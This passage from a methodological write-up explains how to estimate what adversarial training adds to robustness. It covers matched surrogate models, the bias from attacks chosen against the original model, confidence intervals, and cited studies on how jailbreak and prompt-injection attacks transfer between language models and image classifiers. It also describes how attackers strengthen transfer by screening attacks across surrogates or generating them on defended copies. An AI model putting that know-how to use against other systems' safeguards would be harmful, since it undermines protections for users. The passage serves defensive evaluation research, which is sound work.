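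If the defended model starts from the same base model as the original, resampling the original's answers to such ready-made prompts therefore removes nearly all of the bias. If the defended model has its own pretraining run, that difference may account for a few points of its apparent gain. The bias can also be larger for small sets of prompts. Chang and colleagues ranked the 91 templates by their success on one model and checked whether the best one was also the best on another. It was in 67% of pairs with the same base model and in 27% of pairs from separate pretraining runs. When one template led another by 10 to 20 percentage points, a new post-training seed reversed the order 2.2% of the time and a new pretraining run reversed it 25.3% of the time. Developers who test a defence only against the template that worked best on the original have probably picked one that suits that run unusually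 well.

Retraining also changes how often a model breaks overall, which can favour either model in a comparison. The standard deviation of this rate was 2.7 percentage points between base models of one recipe and 2.1 points between post-training seeds. Two models that differ only in their post-training seed thus typically differ by about three points, although they rank the prompts almost identically. A small gain for a single defended model over a single surrogate could therefore be chance, even with hardly any selection effect. When two data recipes were compared using one model each, 23.4% of the comparisons ranked the recipes in the opposite order to the averages of all six models per recipe.

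### Repeating a run from its own seed

Researchers usually get a second training run by changing the seed. To test whether the seed determines which jailbreaks work, Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the DataDecide models twice more from its original seed. Each rerun started with the same weights as the original and read the data in the same order. In a separate test of runs started this way, most of the weights differed after a single training step. By the end of the first full rerun, its weights were 94% as far from the original's as those of a run with a different seed.

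After post-training, models from the three runs with the same seed correlated slightly more than models from runs with different seeds, at 0.844 against 0.814. On harmless requests that a model might wrongly refuse, however, the same-seed runs agreed less than the others, at 0.819 against 0.851. Two further runs shared either the initial weights or the data order with an existing model. Both kinds of pair correlated at 0.822, and pairs that shared neither at 0.823.

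Models with the same base model evidently agree because they inherit the same pretrained weights. An evaluator who repeats pretraining does not need the original's seed, and using it would not recreate the original. The inherited weights still have a recognisable effect on a model's behaviour after new post-training. Using only the non-refusal rates, Chang and colleagues matched each model to the other model with the same base in all 75 cases, and 50 random prompts were enough 98% of the time.

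Chang and colleagues traced part of this inheritance to the models' internal activity. Earlier researchers had found a direction in that activity associated with refusal, so a single number describes how far a prompt pushes the model along it. Chang's team took these numbers from one pretraining run and imposed them, prompt by prompt, on a model from another. Models from separate runs agree less than models with a common base, and the change closed about half of that gap. When the team assigned the numbers to the wrong prompts, agreement fell. They tested only one data recipe at one point in the network, and the share of the gap closed ranged from 40% to 62% across individual pairs.

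*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) reached a compatible conclusion using a different method. A jailbreak's transfer depended on how strong it was on the source model and how similarly the source and target models represented prompts internally. Training the source to imitate the target's answers to harmless prompts increased transfer, which suggests that similarity itself helps attacks transfer.

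Even starting from a different branch of the same base model can affect the results. To check their post-training, Chang and colleagues tried to reproduce a released version of OLMo 2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, starting from the base weights named in its documentation. Their model correlated with the released one at only 0.811 before noise correction, while two of their own attempts correlated with each other at 0.933. They compared weights and found that the institute had started from another branch in the same repository. When they started from that branch too, the correlation with the released model rose to 0.949.

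Such differences can stay hidden until late in training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared branches of one pretraining run that were trained on different data at the end. After SFT, all six alternatives were statistically indistinguishable in their refusals from a branch trained on safety-related text, but after identical DPO, five of the six differed significantly from it. These differences came from the choice of data, so the experiment does not measure variation due to chance, but it shows that two models can refuse alike after one stage of training and diverge in the next, even when that stage is the same for both.

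### Fine-tuning, optimised attacks and larger models

The effect of a new post-training seed is not small for every kind of fine-tuning. When Bartolo and colleagues retrained RoBERTa on the ordinary questions, it could answer some questions that the original model had got wrong. RoBERTa is a published pretrained model, so they presumably repeated only the fine-tuning. Chang and colleagues cite work on BERT in which a new fine-tuning seed caused more disagreement on individual predictions than a new pretraining seed. Fine-tuning for a single task usually gives the model a new output layer with random weights, whereas the post-training seed in the jailbreak study changed only the order of the examples.

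The attacks also differed. The questions for RoBERTa came from people who kept trying until that model failed, whereas nobody wrote or adjusted the 3,212 jailbreak prompts to beat any of the 150 models. Prompts from public collections have usually worked on some other model already, and they tend to exploit weaknesses that many models share. Optimised attacks can be far more specific, like the malware samples tuned to one training run. The 7% loss that Chang and colleagues measured after a new pretraining run is therefore weak evidence about attacks tuned to one chatbot. Repeating their comparison with prompts optimised against one of the models would show whether a shared base model still protects the evaluator from the bias, but nobody has done this yet.

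None of the 150 models went through adversarial training. They all learned from the same preference pairs, which the Allen Institute for AI had built from its own model's answers. In adversarial training, developers find new training examples by attacking the current model, so a second run would produce different examples as well as a different order. That could make defended models vary more than the study's post-training seeds suggest. Chang and colleagues also left out the final stage of OLMo 2's post-training, reinforcement learning. In that stage a model learns from its own answers, so small differences between runs could grow further.

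The largest models in the study had one billion parameters, far fewer than those behind commercial chatbots, and the results at smaller sizes show no clear trend to extrapolate. For one data recipe, a new pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at one billion. Those figures include every answer that is not a refusal. When Chang and colleagues counted only harmful answers, the drop grew from 0.064 at 150 million to 0.165 at one billion. The smallest models seldom refused a jailbreak, which left less room for differences between runs.

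## Training matched surrogates and estimating the defence's effect

To estimate how much adversarial training contributes, evaluators compare the average attack success rate of several matched surrogates with that of several defended models.

### The procedure

1. Write down the undefended recipe in full: architecture, data, hyperparameters, stopping rule and starting checkpoint (the saved weights from which training begins). The defended recipe is the same, with adversarial training added.
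2. Collect attacks on the original model and keep those that succeed.
3. Divide them into training attacks and test attacks. Keep the test attacks out of all training, tuning and choice of checkpoints.
4. Train $K$ matched surrogates with the undefended recipe, each with a new seed.
5. Train $L$ defended models with the defended recipe, each with a new seed.
6. Put the test attacks to all $K+L$ models, with the same judge and the same number of sampled answers per attack.
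7. Subtract the defended models' mean attack success rate from the surrogates' mean. Leave the original out of both.

The split in step 3 should keep related attacks on the same side. If an attacker wrote twenty rewordings of one jailbreak and the developers trained on fifteen of them, testing on the other five would mostly measure the defended model's memorization of that jailbreak.

Step 5 repeats the whole defence, including the search for training attacks if the recipe has one. If people wrote the training attacks by hand, collecting new ones for every run is rarely affordable. In that case, the runs can share one collection, but the result applies only to models trained on that collection.

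### What has to match

Training settings can change a model's resistance to replayed attacks as much as a defence does. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2026) trained CIFAR10 image classifiers without any defence and varied one hyperparameter at a time, averaging three runs per value. They tested the classifiers against two kinds of attack, with the same limit on how far each pixel could change. For the transfer attack, they generated adversarial images on a group of ten other models with default settings and replayed them, much as in a static evaluation. For the query attack, the attacker could send 500 inputs to the classifier under test and use its outputs to improve the attack. The results for single networks depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update.

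| Learning rate | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under the transfer attack | Accuracy under the query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (default) | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |

A static evaluation would show a gain of 48 points from the top row to the bottom, although the network in the bottom row is easier to fool by direct attack. Zimmer and Karame attribute this to the smoothness of the loss. With a low learning rate, training tends to end at a solution where the loss curves sharply around each input. Its gradients then agree less with those of other networks, so attacks generated on those networks push the image in the wrong direction. An attacker who can query the network itself benefits from the sharp curvature, because a smaller change can cause an error.

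Other hyperparameters had similar but weaker effects. In ensembles of networks that each trained on the full dataset, a batch size of 2,048 instead of 128 raised accuracy under the transfer attack to 26%, and very low weight decay (a penalty on large weights) raised it to about 27%. No change to the momentum, which carries part of each update over to the next, raised it above 4%. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 raised accuracy under the transfer attack only from 11% to 20%, and accuracy on ordinary images fell from 69% to 47%.

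The amount of training data also affects accuracy under transfer attack. At the default learning rate, an ensemble of seven networks that each trained on all the CIFAR10 training images had 0% accuracy under the attack. When the seven networks divided the same images among themselves, accuracy was 63%. Developers who replace some ordinary examples with adversarial ones when training the defended model should therefore replace them with other ordinary examples when training the surrogates, so that the defended model and the surrogates train on the same number of examples.

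Developers can easily overlook the number of updates when matching surrogates to the defended model. If they add 10,000 adversarial examples and keep the number of epochs (passes through the data) fixed, the defended model gets more updates than the original did. To match it, the surrogates need 10,000 extra ordinary examples, either new or repeated.

Runs that share a stopping rule can still differ in length. Zimmer and Karame used early stopping, which ends training when results on validation data no longer improve. Their runs lasted 186 epochs on average with default settings and 41 with the best settings they found. Training on adversarial data could also change when a run stops. Giving both arms the same fixed number of updates avoids this problem. If the original's training recipe includes early stopping, both arms should apply the same rule to the same ordinary validation data, and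 the evaluator should report how long each run lasted.

The starting checkpoint can add robustness. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports that a CIFAR10 network that began with adversarial pretraining classified 52.9% of images correctly under an attack with 100 steps and 1,000 random restarts. This was 7.1 points above the baseline without this pretraining, even though the baseline faced a weaker attack. If a defended model started from such a checkpoint and its surrogate started from ordinary weights, the evaluator could not separate the benefit of the checkpoint from that of the later training.

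The surrogate's architecture has to match for the same reason. It must keep any part of the defended system that developers did not add for protection, such as a new way of preparing the input. Carlini and colleagues recommend removing only the defence and attacking what remains. If the model still looks robust, one of the other changes is probably interfering with the attack. A matched surrogate allows the same check because it keeps those changes.

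### Three starting points

Which random steps a surrogate should repeat depends on where the defended model began.

| Start of the defended model | What each surrogate repeats with a new seed | Data for the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| New random weights | All of training | The original's data, with the amount matched to the defended model's |
| A base model that the original also used | Only the fine-tuning or post-training | The same fine-tuning data, with ordinary examples in place of adversarial ones |
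| The original model | Only the additional training | Ordinary examples, for as many updates as the defended model received |

When a model is trained from new random weights, every stage of its training involves new randomness, so its surrogates also need to be trained from new random weights through every stage. For a language model, this includes pretraining, which few evaluators can afford to repeat.

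Most developers fine-tune from a shared base model, and for them repeating pretraining would be a mistake. Chang and colleagues found differences between pretraining runs, so the attacks would probably work less often on surrogates with a new base, making the defence look weaker than it is.

The third case is common when developers patch a model that is already in use. Here the surrogates also start from the original's weights, on which every test attack worked, so almost all the attacks may still work on them. This high success rate is the right baseline because the defended models started with the same weaknesses. Suppose the attacks work at a rate of 0.97 on copies of the original after further ordinary training, 0.82 on undefended models from new runs and 0.60 on the defended models. The further adversarial training has lowered the rate by 0.37, but an evaluator who used the new runs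 as a baseline would report a reduction of only 0.22.

Some developers skip the additional ordinary training and compare the defended models with the unchanged checkpoint. In *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026) built a detector that removes malicious instructions from the text an AI agent reads. They trained the undefended detector with four seeds and each adversarially trained version with three, more repetition than most evaluations have, and calculated 95% intervals over the seeds. All the adversarial runs continue from a single checkpoint for three more epochs, at a learning rate of 0.00003 instead of 0.001. The undefended baseline is that checkpoint with no further training.

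Of the detector versions tested, the closest to a matched control gives adversarial examples a weight of only 0.001 in the loss. The AgentDyn benchmark gives an agent realistic tasks, with or without malicious instructions in the text. Another language model wrote new attacks against each version of the detector.

| Detector | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
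| Unchanged checkpoint | 36.7% | 8.6% |
| Adversarial weight 0.001 | 27.3% | 10.7% |
| Adversarial weight 0.01 | 24.7% | 6.9% |

Compared with the unchanged checkpoint, a weight of 0.01 lowers usefulness by 12 points and attack success by less than two. Compared with the version trained on almost no adversarial data, it lowers usefulness by less than three points and attack success by nearly four. The unmatched baseline may therefore make the defence look worse, but the difference could also be chance, since the unchanged checkpoint's 36.7% seems to be a lucky score. When its detection threshold was 0.25 instead of 0.5, the same undefended detector let the agent complete only 18.3% of tasks, and at 0.75 only 23.3%. Training the checkpoint for three more epochs on ordinary data, with several seeds, would have shown how much of the difference came from the extra training.

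### Equal settings or equal tuning

Identical hyperparameters can still favour either the surrogates or the defended models. Developers usually choose them for the undefended model, and adversarial training may need more updates or a different learning rate. If it does, the defended models perform worse than they could, and the comparison understates what the defence can achieve. If developers instead choose the settings for the defended models, the surrogates are at a disadvantage.

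The best approach is to tune both arms on an equal budget. The evaluator searches the same ranges of settings with the same number of trials in each arm, and picks each winner by the same criterion, using validation attacks that are not in the test set. Ziegler and colleagues came close by running the same search for each version of their injury classifier. But they searched over seeds as well as learning rates, so a winner could have been chosen because of a lucky seed. The evaluator should therefore retrain each arm with its chosen settings and new seeds before the final test.

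Results from Zimmer and Karame suggest how misleading a comparison with unequal budgets can be. They searched 100 hyperparameter combinations for settings that held up against both transfer and query attacks, and compared the best one with adversarial training.

| Single network | Ordinary images | Transfer attack | Query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| Tuned settings, no defence | 87% | 51% | 30% |
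| Adversarial training | 86% | 69% | 68% |

Against the transfer attack, adversarial training gains 69 points over the default network and 18 over the tuned network. Against the query attack, the gains are 42 and 38 points, so tuning makes much less difference. An evaluator who tuned only the defended arm and then replayed old attacks could credit the defence with a large gain that tuning hyperparameters alone would have produced. The tuning criterion should also include more than replayed attacks, because otherwise the search may only find settings that make transfer difficult.

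With equal settings, the difference between the arms is the effect of replacing ordinary data with adversarial data in one particular recipe. Equal tuning instead measures the benefit a developer could expect from adopting the defence and adjusting everything else to suit it, but the tuned undefended models are no longer matched surrogates, because their hyperparameters differ from the original's. Evaluators who can run only one comparison should probably start with equal settings, which need no search and leave fewer choices open to dispute. Equal tuning is worth the extra computation if the defended models show signs of poor training, such as low accuracy on ordinary data or a loss that is still falling when training ends.

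### The estimator

Let $s_1,\dots,s_K$ be the surrogates, $d_1,\dots,d_L$ the defended models and $A$ the set of test attacks. The estimated effect of the defence is

$$\hat\Delta=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{ASR}(s_k,A)-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\mathrm{ASR}(d_l,A)$$

A positive value means the defended models fail less often. The first mean estimates $U$, the attacks' success rate on a new undefended run, and the second estimates $D$, their success rate on a new defended run.

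The estimator is unbiased if its average over many repetitions of the training would equal $U-D$ for that attack set. This requires that the test attacks were chosen without using the tested models and were kept out of training and tuning. The evaluator must also report every run, or exclude failed runs by a rule that does not depend on the test attacks, such as a minimum accuracy on ordinary data that applies to both arms. The recipes must differ only in the defence, or the estimate will include the effect of the other differences. The attack set $A$ need not be a fair sample of all possible attacks, because selection against the original affects the surrogates and the defended models in the same way.

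Errors by the judge also bias the estimate. If the judge labels a share $f$ of harmless answers as harmful and misses a share $g$ of harmful ones, a true success rate of $u$ appears as $f+(1-f-g)u$. The difference between the arms then shrinks to $(1-f-g)$ times its true size. For example, if $f$ is 0.2 and $g$ is 0.1, a true effect of 0.22 appears as about 0.15. This correction holds only if $f$ and $g$ are the same in both arms. Adversarial training can change the style of a model's refusals, which may change the judge's error rates, so the evaluator should check a sample of answers from each arm by hand.

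If all the models share a base, the estimate applies to that base. To generalise to new pretraining runs, an evaluator needs to train one surrogate and one defended model from each of several bases. Subtracting within each pair removes the differences between bases that affect both models equally. The spread of the paired differences gives the standard error, and the estimate's precision depends on the number of bases rather than the number of models.

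### A worked example

An evaluator might train five surrogates and three defended models, then test them on 500 attacks like those in the earlier example with strong and weak attacks. A matched surrogate's expected rate on those attacks was 0.82.

| | Attack success rates | Mean | Variance between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogates | 0.80, 0.84, 0.78, 0.86, 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.0010 |
| Defended models | 0.58, 0.64, 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.0012 |

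The estimated effect is 0.82 − 0.60 = 0.22. The naive comparison with the original's rate of 1.00 would give 0.40. Adding the original to the surrogates as a sixth undefended model would raise their mean to 0.85 and the estimate to 0.25, so including even one model used in the selection biases the result.

The standard error combines the variation in both arms:

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{0.0010}{5}+\frac{0.0012}{3}}\approx 0.024$$

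With so few runs, the evaluator should use Welch's method, which allows the two arms to have different variances and widens the interval to reflect how poorly a few runs determine them. It gives the number of degrees of freedom as

$$\nu=\frac{(0.0002+0.0004)^2}{0.0002^2/4+0.0004^2/2}=4$$

The multiplier for a 95% interval with four degrees of freedom is 2.78, compared with 1.96 for a large sample. The interval is 0.22 ± 0.07, or about 0.15 to 0.29. It excludes zero, so the data support a real benefit, and it also excludes the naive estimate of 0.40.

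An evaluator with only one model in each arm could have measured almost any effect from 0.14 to 0.28. The low end comes from pairing the weakest defended model with the most robust surrogate, and the high end from pairing a defended model at 0.58 with the surrogate at 0.86.

### More attacks or more runs

The 500 attempts on each surrogate share its weights, so their results are not independent. If a training run happens to produce a vulnerable model, many of that model's results shift together. The usual formula for proportions assumes that all 2,500 attempts on undefended models and all 1,500 on defended ones are independent. It would give a standard error of 0.015 and an interval of 0.19 to 0.25, less than half as wide as the correct one.

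For a classifier that always gives the same output for the same input, the variance of one run's success rate on $n$ fixed attacks is

$$\mathrm{Var}=\frac{v}{n}+\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)c$$

Here $v$ is the average run-to-run variance of a single attack's result. The covariance $c$ measures how much two attacks' results rise and fall together across runs. Adding attacks reduces only the first term.

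In the example, every attack works with a probability of 0.9 or 0.1, so $v$ is 0.09 and $v/n$ is 0.00018. The surrogates' variance is 0.0010, so $c$ is about 0.00082. With 5,000 attacks instead of 500, the standard deviation between surrogates would fall only from 0.032 to 0.029. If the defended runs vary about as much, comparing one surrogate with one defended model gives a standard error of at least 0.04, however many attacks the evaluator adds. The evaluator also can't estimate that error with only one model per arm.

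Chang and colleagues collected more than 64,000 answers from each model, so the differences of two to three points they found between seeds are probably shared variation of this kind.

More training runs reduce both terms. If each arm has a variance of 0.0011 between runs, the 95% interval narrows as follows:

| Runs in each arm | Half-width of the interval |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.05 |
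| 10 | 0.03 |

Going from two runs to three narrows the interval considerably because the Welch multiplier falls from 4.30 to 2.78. In the worked example, adding two defended models would narrow the interval from ±0.07 to about ±0.05, if they varied as much as the first three. Adding two surrogates would barely change it, because most of the uncertainty comes from the three defended models.

None of these intervals includes the uncertainty from the choice of attacks. An evaluator who wants to generalise to new attacks of the same kind also has to resample the attack set, keeping related attacks together. Adding more attacks does reduce this part of the uncertainty.

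### Earlier evaluations with retrained baselines

A few researchers have trained undefended models repeatedly, though not always for this comparison. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* treats retraining with a new seed as a possible defence. *Utilizing a null class to restrict decision spaces* (2020) reports on 30 sets of handwritten-digit classifiers, each trained with a different seed. Every set had one ordinary model and seven that had also learned to put meaningless images into an extra class. The attacks on the defended models were generated from the ordinary model in the same set, which was also the baseline, and this biased the comparison. Using 30 seeds averages out chance differences between runs but doesn't remove the bias, because it recurs in every set. Testing each set's attacks on the ordinary models from the other 29 sets would have removed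 it without any new training.

Bartolo and colleagues ran the more useful comparison. Besides retraining the models on the full set of ordinary reading-comprehension questions, they trained each model on either 10,000 ordinary questions or 10,000 that people had written to defeat it. Both sets of 10,000 used the same passages, so the difference in results can't be due to the number of questions or the choice of passages. They used ten seeds for every condition. The table counts any answer that does not exactly match the reference as a successful attack, and the intervals are calculated from their means and standard deviations using Welch's method.

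| Model | Attack success, ordinary training | Attack success, adversarial training | Effect in points (95% interval) | Naive gain over the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 92.9% | 94.7% | −1.8 (−2.3 to −1.3) | 5.3 |
| BERT | 84.4% | 62.6% | 21.8 (19.9 to 23.7) | 37.4 |
| RoBERTa | 89.0% | 69.8% | 19.2 (18.2 to 20.2) | 30.2 |

For BERT and RoBERTa, the naive comparison overstates the gain by more than half. For BiDAF it has the wrong sign, because the model trained on adversarial questions did slightly worse on such questions than the one trained on ordinary questions. The models trained on ordinary questions are a fair baseline for the adversarially trained ones, since both were trained on only 10,000 questions. They are not strictly matched surrogates for the original models, which were trained on nearly 88,000.

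### Antares-Smaug

In *Antares-Smaug* (November 2026), Khan and P included both a control with ordinary data and a second seed of an undefended recipe. They attacked Laya, an open model that reads a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. Software might use such a model to sort customer messages, and a sender could add a sentence telling the model which option to choose.

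Khan and P wrote 81 automatic edits and applied them to 566 test items. Some add commands or falsely claim that a reviewer has already confirmed the answer, while others insert invisible characters or replace letters with lookalikes. Khan and P applied the same edits to every model, whether or not an edit had worked on an earlier one, so the attack set has no selection effect. They divided the edits into families, using four for adversarial training and keeping nine for testing.

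The defended models and the control all start from the released version of Laya. They share 2,818 training examples, the seed and the other training settings. Each gets another 761 examples, which are unchanged copies of existing examples for the control and the same examples with attacks added for the defended models. The control is the second of the three starting points, trained on ordinary data instead of adversarial data for the same number of updates. One flaw is that 109 of the shared examples already contain written attacks, so the control has had a little adversarial training too.

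For the model trained on all four families, the success rate of new kinds of attack sentence fell from 33.4% in the control to 3.4%. For invisible characters and other edits that contain no instruction, it fell only from 25.4% to 20.2%.

To estimate the noise, Khan and P trained a second undefended model, also without the 761 extra examples, using a new seed. The success rates of the two undefended models differed by 1.1 points on average over the 13 families of attack. Khan and P conclude that smaller differences between models are indistinguishable from noise. That threshold is too low, because 1.1 points is only the average gap between two undefended models. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, about two in five would exceed 1.1 points, and a difference would have to reach about 2.7 points to fall outside the range that covers 95% of them. On the new attack sentences, the gap between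 the two seeds was 2.3 points.

The drop of 30 points is far outside this range, so chance differences between training runs are very unlikely to explain it. Attacks that edited the option descriptions or added a decoy option succeeded 2.1 points less often after training on all four families, but a new seed could produce a drop of that size without any defence. The published interval for that drop, 1.4 to 3.0 points, excludes zero, but Khan and P obtained it by resampling test items, so it does not account for variation between training runs.

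Khan and P acknowledge that they ran each adversarial fine-tune with only one seed. The noise estimate comes from a single pair of undefended models and may not apply to defended ones, which could vary more. Two or three more seeds for both the control and the main defended model would provide a separate variance estimate for each and allow a Welch confidence interval. The models have only 421 million parameters, and Khan and P ran all their experiments on a single graphics card.

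Their results also show that the measured effect depends on which ordinary data the baseline model trains on. One model trained on extra examples padded with neutral boilerplate, such as a note that a mailing address had not changed, which contained no instruction to choose an option. It still failed on the new attack sentences 15.8 points less often than the control, which trained on unchanged copies, perhaps because it had learned to ignore irrelevant text. A model whose extra examples contained direct commands improved on the control by 30.0 points, but by only about 14 points on the model trained with padded examples. Evaluators should use the padded examples as the baseline to test whether a model needs to see real attacks during training, and the unchanged copies to measure the defence's total benefit.

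## Generating and screening attacks on several surrogate models

Evaluators can also use surrogates to build the attack set, either by generating attacks on several models at once or by generating them on one model and discarding those that fail on others. These attacks depend less on the quirks of a single training run. But any model that helped build the set is no longer a fair baseline on it, for the same reason that the original model isn't.

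### The crossed test

*Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* describes a standard test for attackers who know the defended model's training recipe but not its weights. The evaluator trains $m$ models with that recipe, generates $n$ attacks on each and tries every attack on the other $m-1$ models. The attack success rate is the share of these $m(m-1)n$ trials that succeed. Five models with 100 attacks each give 5 × 4 × 100 = 2,000 trials.

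No model is tested on attacks generated on itself, so the test has no selection effect. An evaluator can run it once with undefended models and once with defended ones, using every model as both source and target. The 2,000 trials come from only five training runs, so a confidence interval that treats the trials as independent will be too narrow. Leaving out each model in turn, as source and as target, shows how much the result depends on any one model.

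The paper criticizes this test for assuming a naive attacker who relies on a single surrogate. An attacker with more resources would generate attacks on several surrogates and screen them before trying them on the real target.

### Generating models and validation models

To imitate this stronger attacker, the evaluator trains $t+v$ models and runs the attack method on the summed losses of the $t$ generating models. The other $v$ models take turns as the target. In each turn, the remaining $v-1$ are validation models, and the evaluator keeps only attacks that fool a set share of them. The target isn't used to generate or screen the attacks it faces, so their success rate against it is a fair estimate for a new training run.

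The experiments used eight models to generate attacks and eight others. To pass screening, an attack had to fool at least five of the seven validation models. The experiments covered nine training schemes, most with some defence, on three datasets of small images. Attacks generated on eight models transferred significantly more often than attacks generated on one, and those that also passed screening transferred more often still. Each model was trained on a random half of the data, because a real attacker may not have all of it. The models therefore differed in training data as well as seed, unlike matched surrogates.

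Fooling eight networks at once takes a larger change to the image than fooling one. For undefended CIFAR10 networks, the average distortion (the straight-line distance between the original and altered images) was 0.17 for attacks on one network and 0.25 for attacks on eight. For the most robust defence in the comparison, it rose from 0.39 to 0.64. Larger changes tend to transfer better anyway, so the paper compared the three strategies at equal distortion. Jailbreak prompts have no equivalent measure, so it is harder to tell whether a screened prompt works because it is more general or just more extreme.

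### What screening does to the bias

The earlier example had 1,000 candidates, half of which break 90% of undefended runs and half 10%. If an attack must succeed on $k$ undefended runs to enter the set, its expected success rate on a new run is

$$U_k=\frac{\mathbb{E}[p^{k+1}]}{\mathbb{E}[p^k]}$$

With $k=1$, this is the formula for attacks that only had to beat the original model.

| Rule for keeping an attack | Candidates kept | Success rate on the models used for screening | Expected success rate on a new undefended run |
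|---|---|---|---|
| Beats one run | 50% | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Beats two out of two | 41% | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Beats three out of three | 36.5% | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Beats at least five out of seven | 49% | 0.91 | 0.90 |

Requiring three successes instead of one raises the expected rate on a new run from 0.82 to 0.90. The selection effect shrinks from 18 points to 10, but an evaluator who used one of the three screening models as the baseline would still credit the defence with those 10 points. Most of the improvement comes from the second run, which removes nearly all the weak attacks. More runs can't raise the rate above 0.90, because even the strong attacks fail on one run in ten.

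The five-out-of-seven rule reaches the same rate and keeps almost all the strong attacks, whereas the three-out-of-three rule discards more than a quarter of them because a single failure is enough to reject an attack. Under the five-out-of-seven rule, the success rate is only about one percentage point higher on the screening models than on a new run. The gap is this small partly because the pool has just two well-separated kinds of attack. If $p$ were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the same rule would give a success rate of 0.86 on the screening models and 0.78 on a new run.

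Screening also changes which attacks the result applies to. Suppose the defended model fails on 66% of the strong attacks and 6% of the weak ones, which gives the rate of 0.60 from the earlier example.

| Attack set | Undefended run | Defended model | Effect of the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Those that beat one run | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Those that beat three runs | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

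All three effects hold, but for different sets of attacks. The last applies only to attacks that transfer widely, which are the ones to worry about if the attacker can't reach the target until the final attempt. An attacker who can keep trying prompts on the target doesn't need attacks that transfer, so the screened set omits much of the risk from that attacker.

Matched surrogates that were not used to build the attack set remove the selection effect, with or without screening. If evaluators can train only a few undefended models, they should use them for the baseline first and screen only if they want to study attacks that transfer widely. The choice of screening models also matters for chatbots, because Chang and colleagues found that models with the same base break on nearly the same prompts. Screening on several such models would mostly remove attacks that had succeeded through a lucky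 response.

### Attacks generated on defended models

Screening on more undefended models doesn't help if the defended model has different weaknesses. *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* tested MagNet, a defence that rejects unusual images and cleans up the rest before classifying them. MagNet often withstood attacks generated on other kinds of model, but was vulnerable to attacks generated on copies of itself.

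Researchers have long known that the choice of source model affects the result. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues trained networks on attacks generated on other, fixed models, then tested them with attacks from a source model held out of training. Carlini and colleagues later advised evaluators to choose a source model as similar as possible to the defended model.

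A source model can resemble the defended model in architecture and data but lack its defence. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured the effect of this mismatch using nine attack methods and 181 image classifiers. They took the defended models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, and never tested a model on attacks generated on itself. On average, attacks from undefended sources raised the error rate of defended CIFAR10 models by 2.5 percentage points, while attacks from a defended source of middling robustness raised it by 9.0 points.

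The gap was wider for the most effective methods. The best attack from an undefended source added 4.6 points to the error rate of the defended CIFAR10 models, while the best from a defended source added 17.2. Fenaux and colleagues tried ten more defended sources, from the weakest to the strongest, and found no consistent relation between a source's robustness and the success of its attacks. An evaluator can therefore use another run of the defence under test as the source and need not look for the most robust model available.

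Fenaux and colleagues also treated the choice of source as a game in which the attacker doesn't know whether the target has a defence. For six of the nine attack methods, they found cases in which the attacker should sometimes use an undefended source, but never more than 17% of the time. An evaluation that uses only undefended sources therefore simulates an attacker who usually makes the worse choice.

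Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, found the same pattern on ImageNet. They generated attacks on an undefended network and a defended one with the same architecture, or on groups of networks for methods that need several sources. Defended sources raised the success rate against defended targets by about 6 points on average, but lowered it by 35 points against an undefended target. One method, GHOST, fooled the highly robust network Swin-L 0.5% of the time with the undefended source and 8.2% with the defended one.

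Djilani and colleagues also tested a defence that mixes the outputs of a robust network and an ordinary one. It ranked second among their nine defended models under AutoAttack, a standard group of attacks that mostly uses the target's own gradients. But when several other methods generated attacks on undefended source models, it did worse than networks with plain adversarial training. They suggest that its ordinary network resembles those source models. If so, an undefended source can also make a defence look worse than its competitors.

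Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, agree about defended targets but not about undefended ones. They trained 36 kinds of image network adversarially and used defended and undefended versions of four of them to generate attacks on larger networks. Attacks from the defended versions were stronger against both defended and undefended targets. They propose that this is because defended networks rely on features that many models share, such as an animal's head and legs, whereas ordinary networks rely more on fine texture. Their evidence for this explanation is maps of the pixels that influenced a few networks, which is suggestive at best.

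Differences in attack strength may explain the disagreement. Awad and colleagues let the attacker change each pixel by up to 16/255 of its range, eight times the limit used in their adversarial training. Both Fenaux and colleagues and Djilani and colleagues used a limit of 4/255 for their main ImageNet results. An attack on shared features could fool undefended networks too if the limit is large enough, even if subtler patterns work better when it is small. The attack methods also differed, and nobody has tested this explanation by varying only the limit.

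### Four combinations of source and target

The evaluator has to decide whether the source and the target are each defended or undefended. Each combination tests something different.

| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended source | How often do old attacks work on a matched surrogate? | How often do old attacks work after adversarial training? |
| Defended source | Do attacks made on a defended model also work on undefended ones? | How often would attacks work if the attacker trained a copy of the defence? |

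The next table gives measured values for the four combinations. The figures from Fenaux and colleagues are increases in error rate over unaltered images, in percentage points, averaged over nine attacks. Those from Awad and colleagues are total error rates. Those from Djilani and colleagues are success rates for GHOST alone, on an undefended ResNet50 and the defended Swin-L.

| Study | Undefended source, undefended target | Undefended source, defended target | Defended source, undefended target | Defended source, defended target |
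|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fenaux and colleagues, CIFAR10 | 71.4 | 2.5 | 20.9 | 9.0 |
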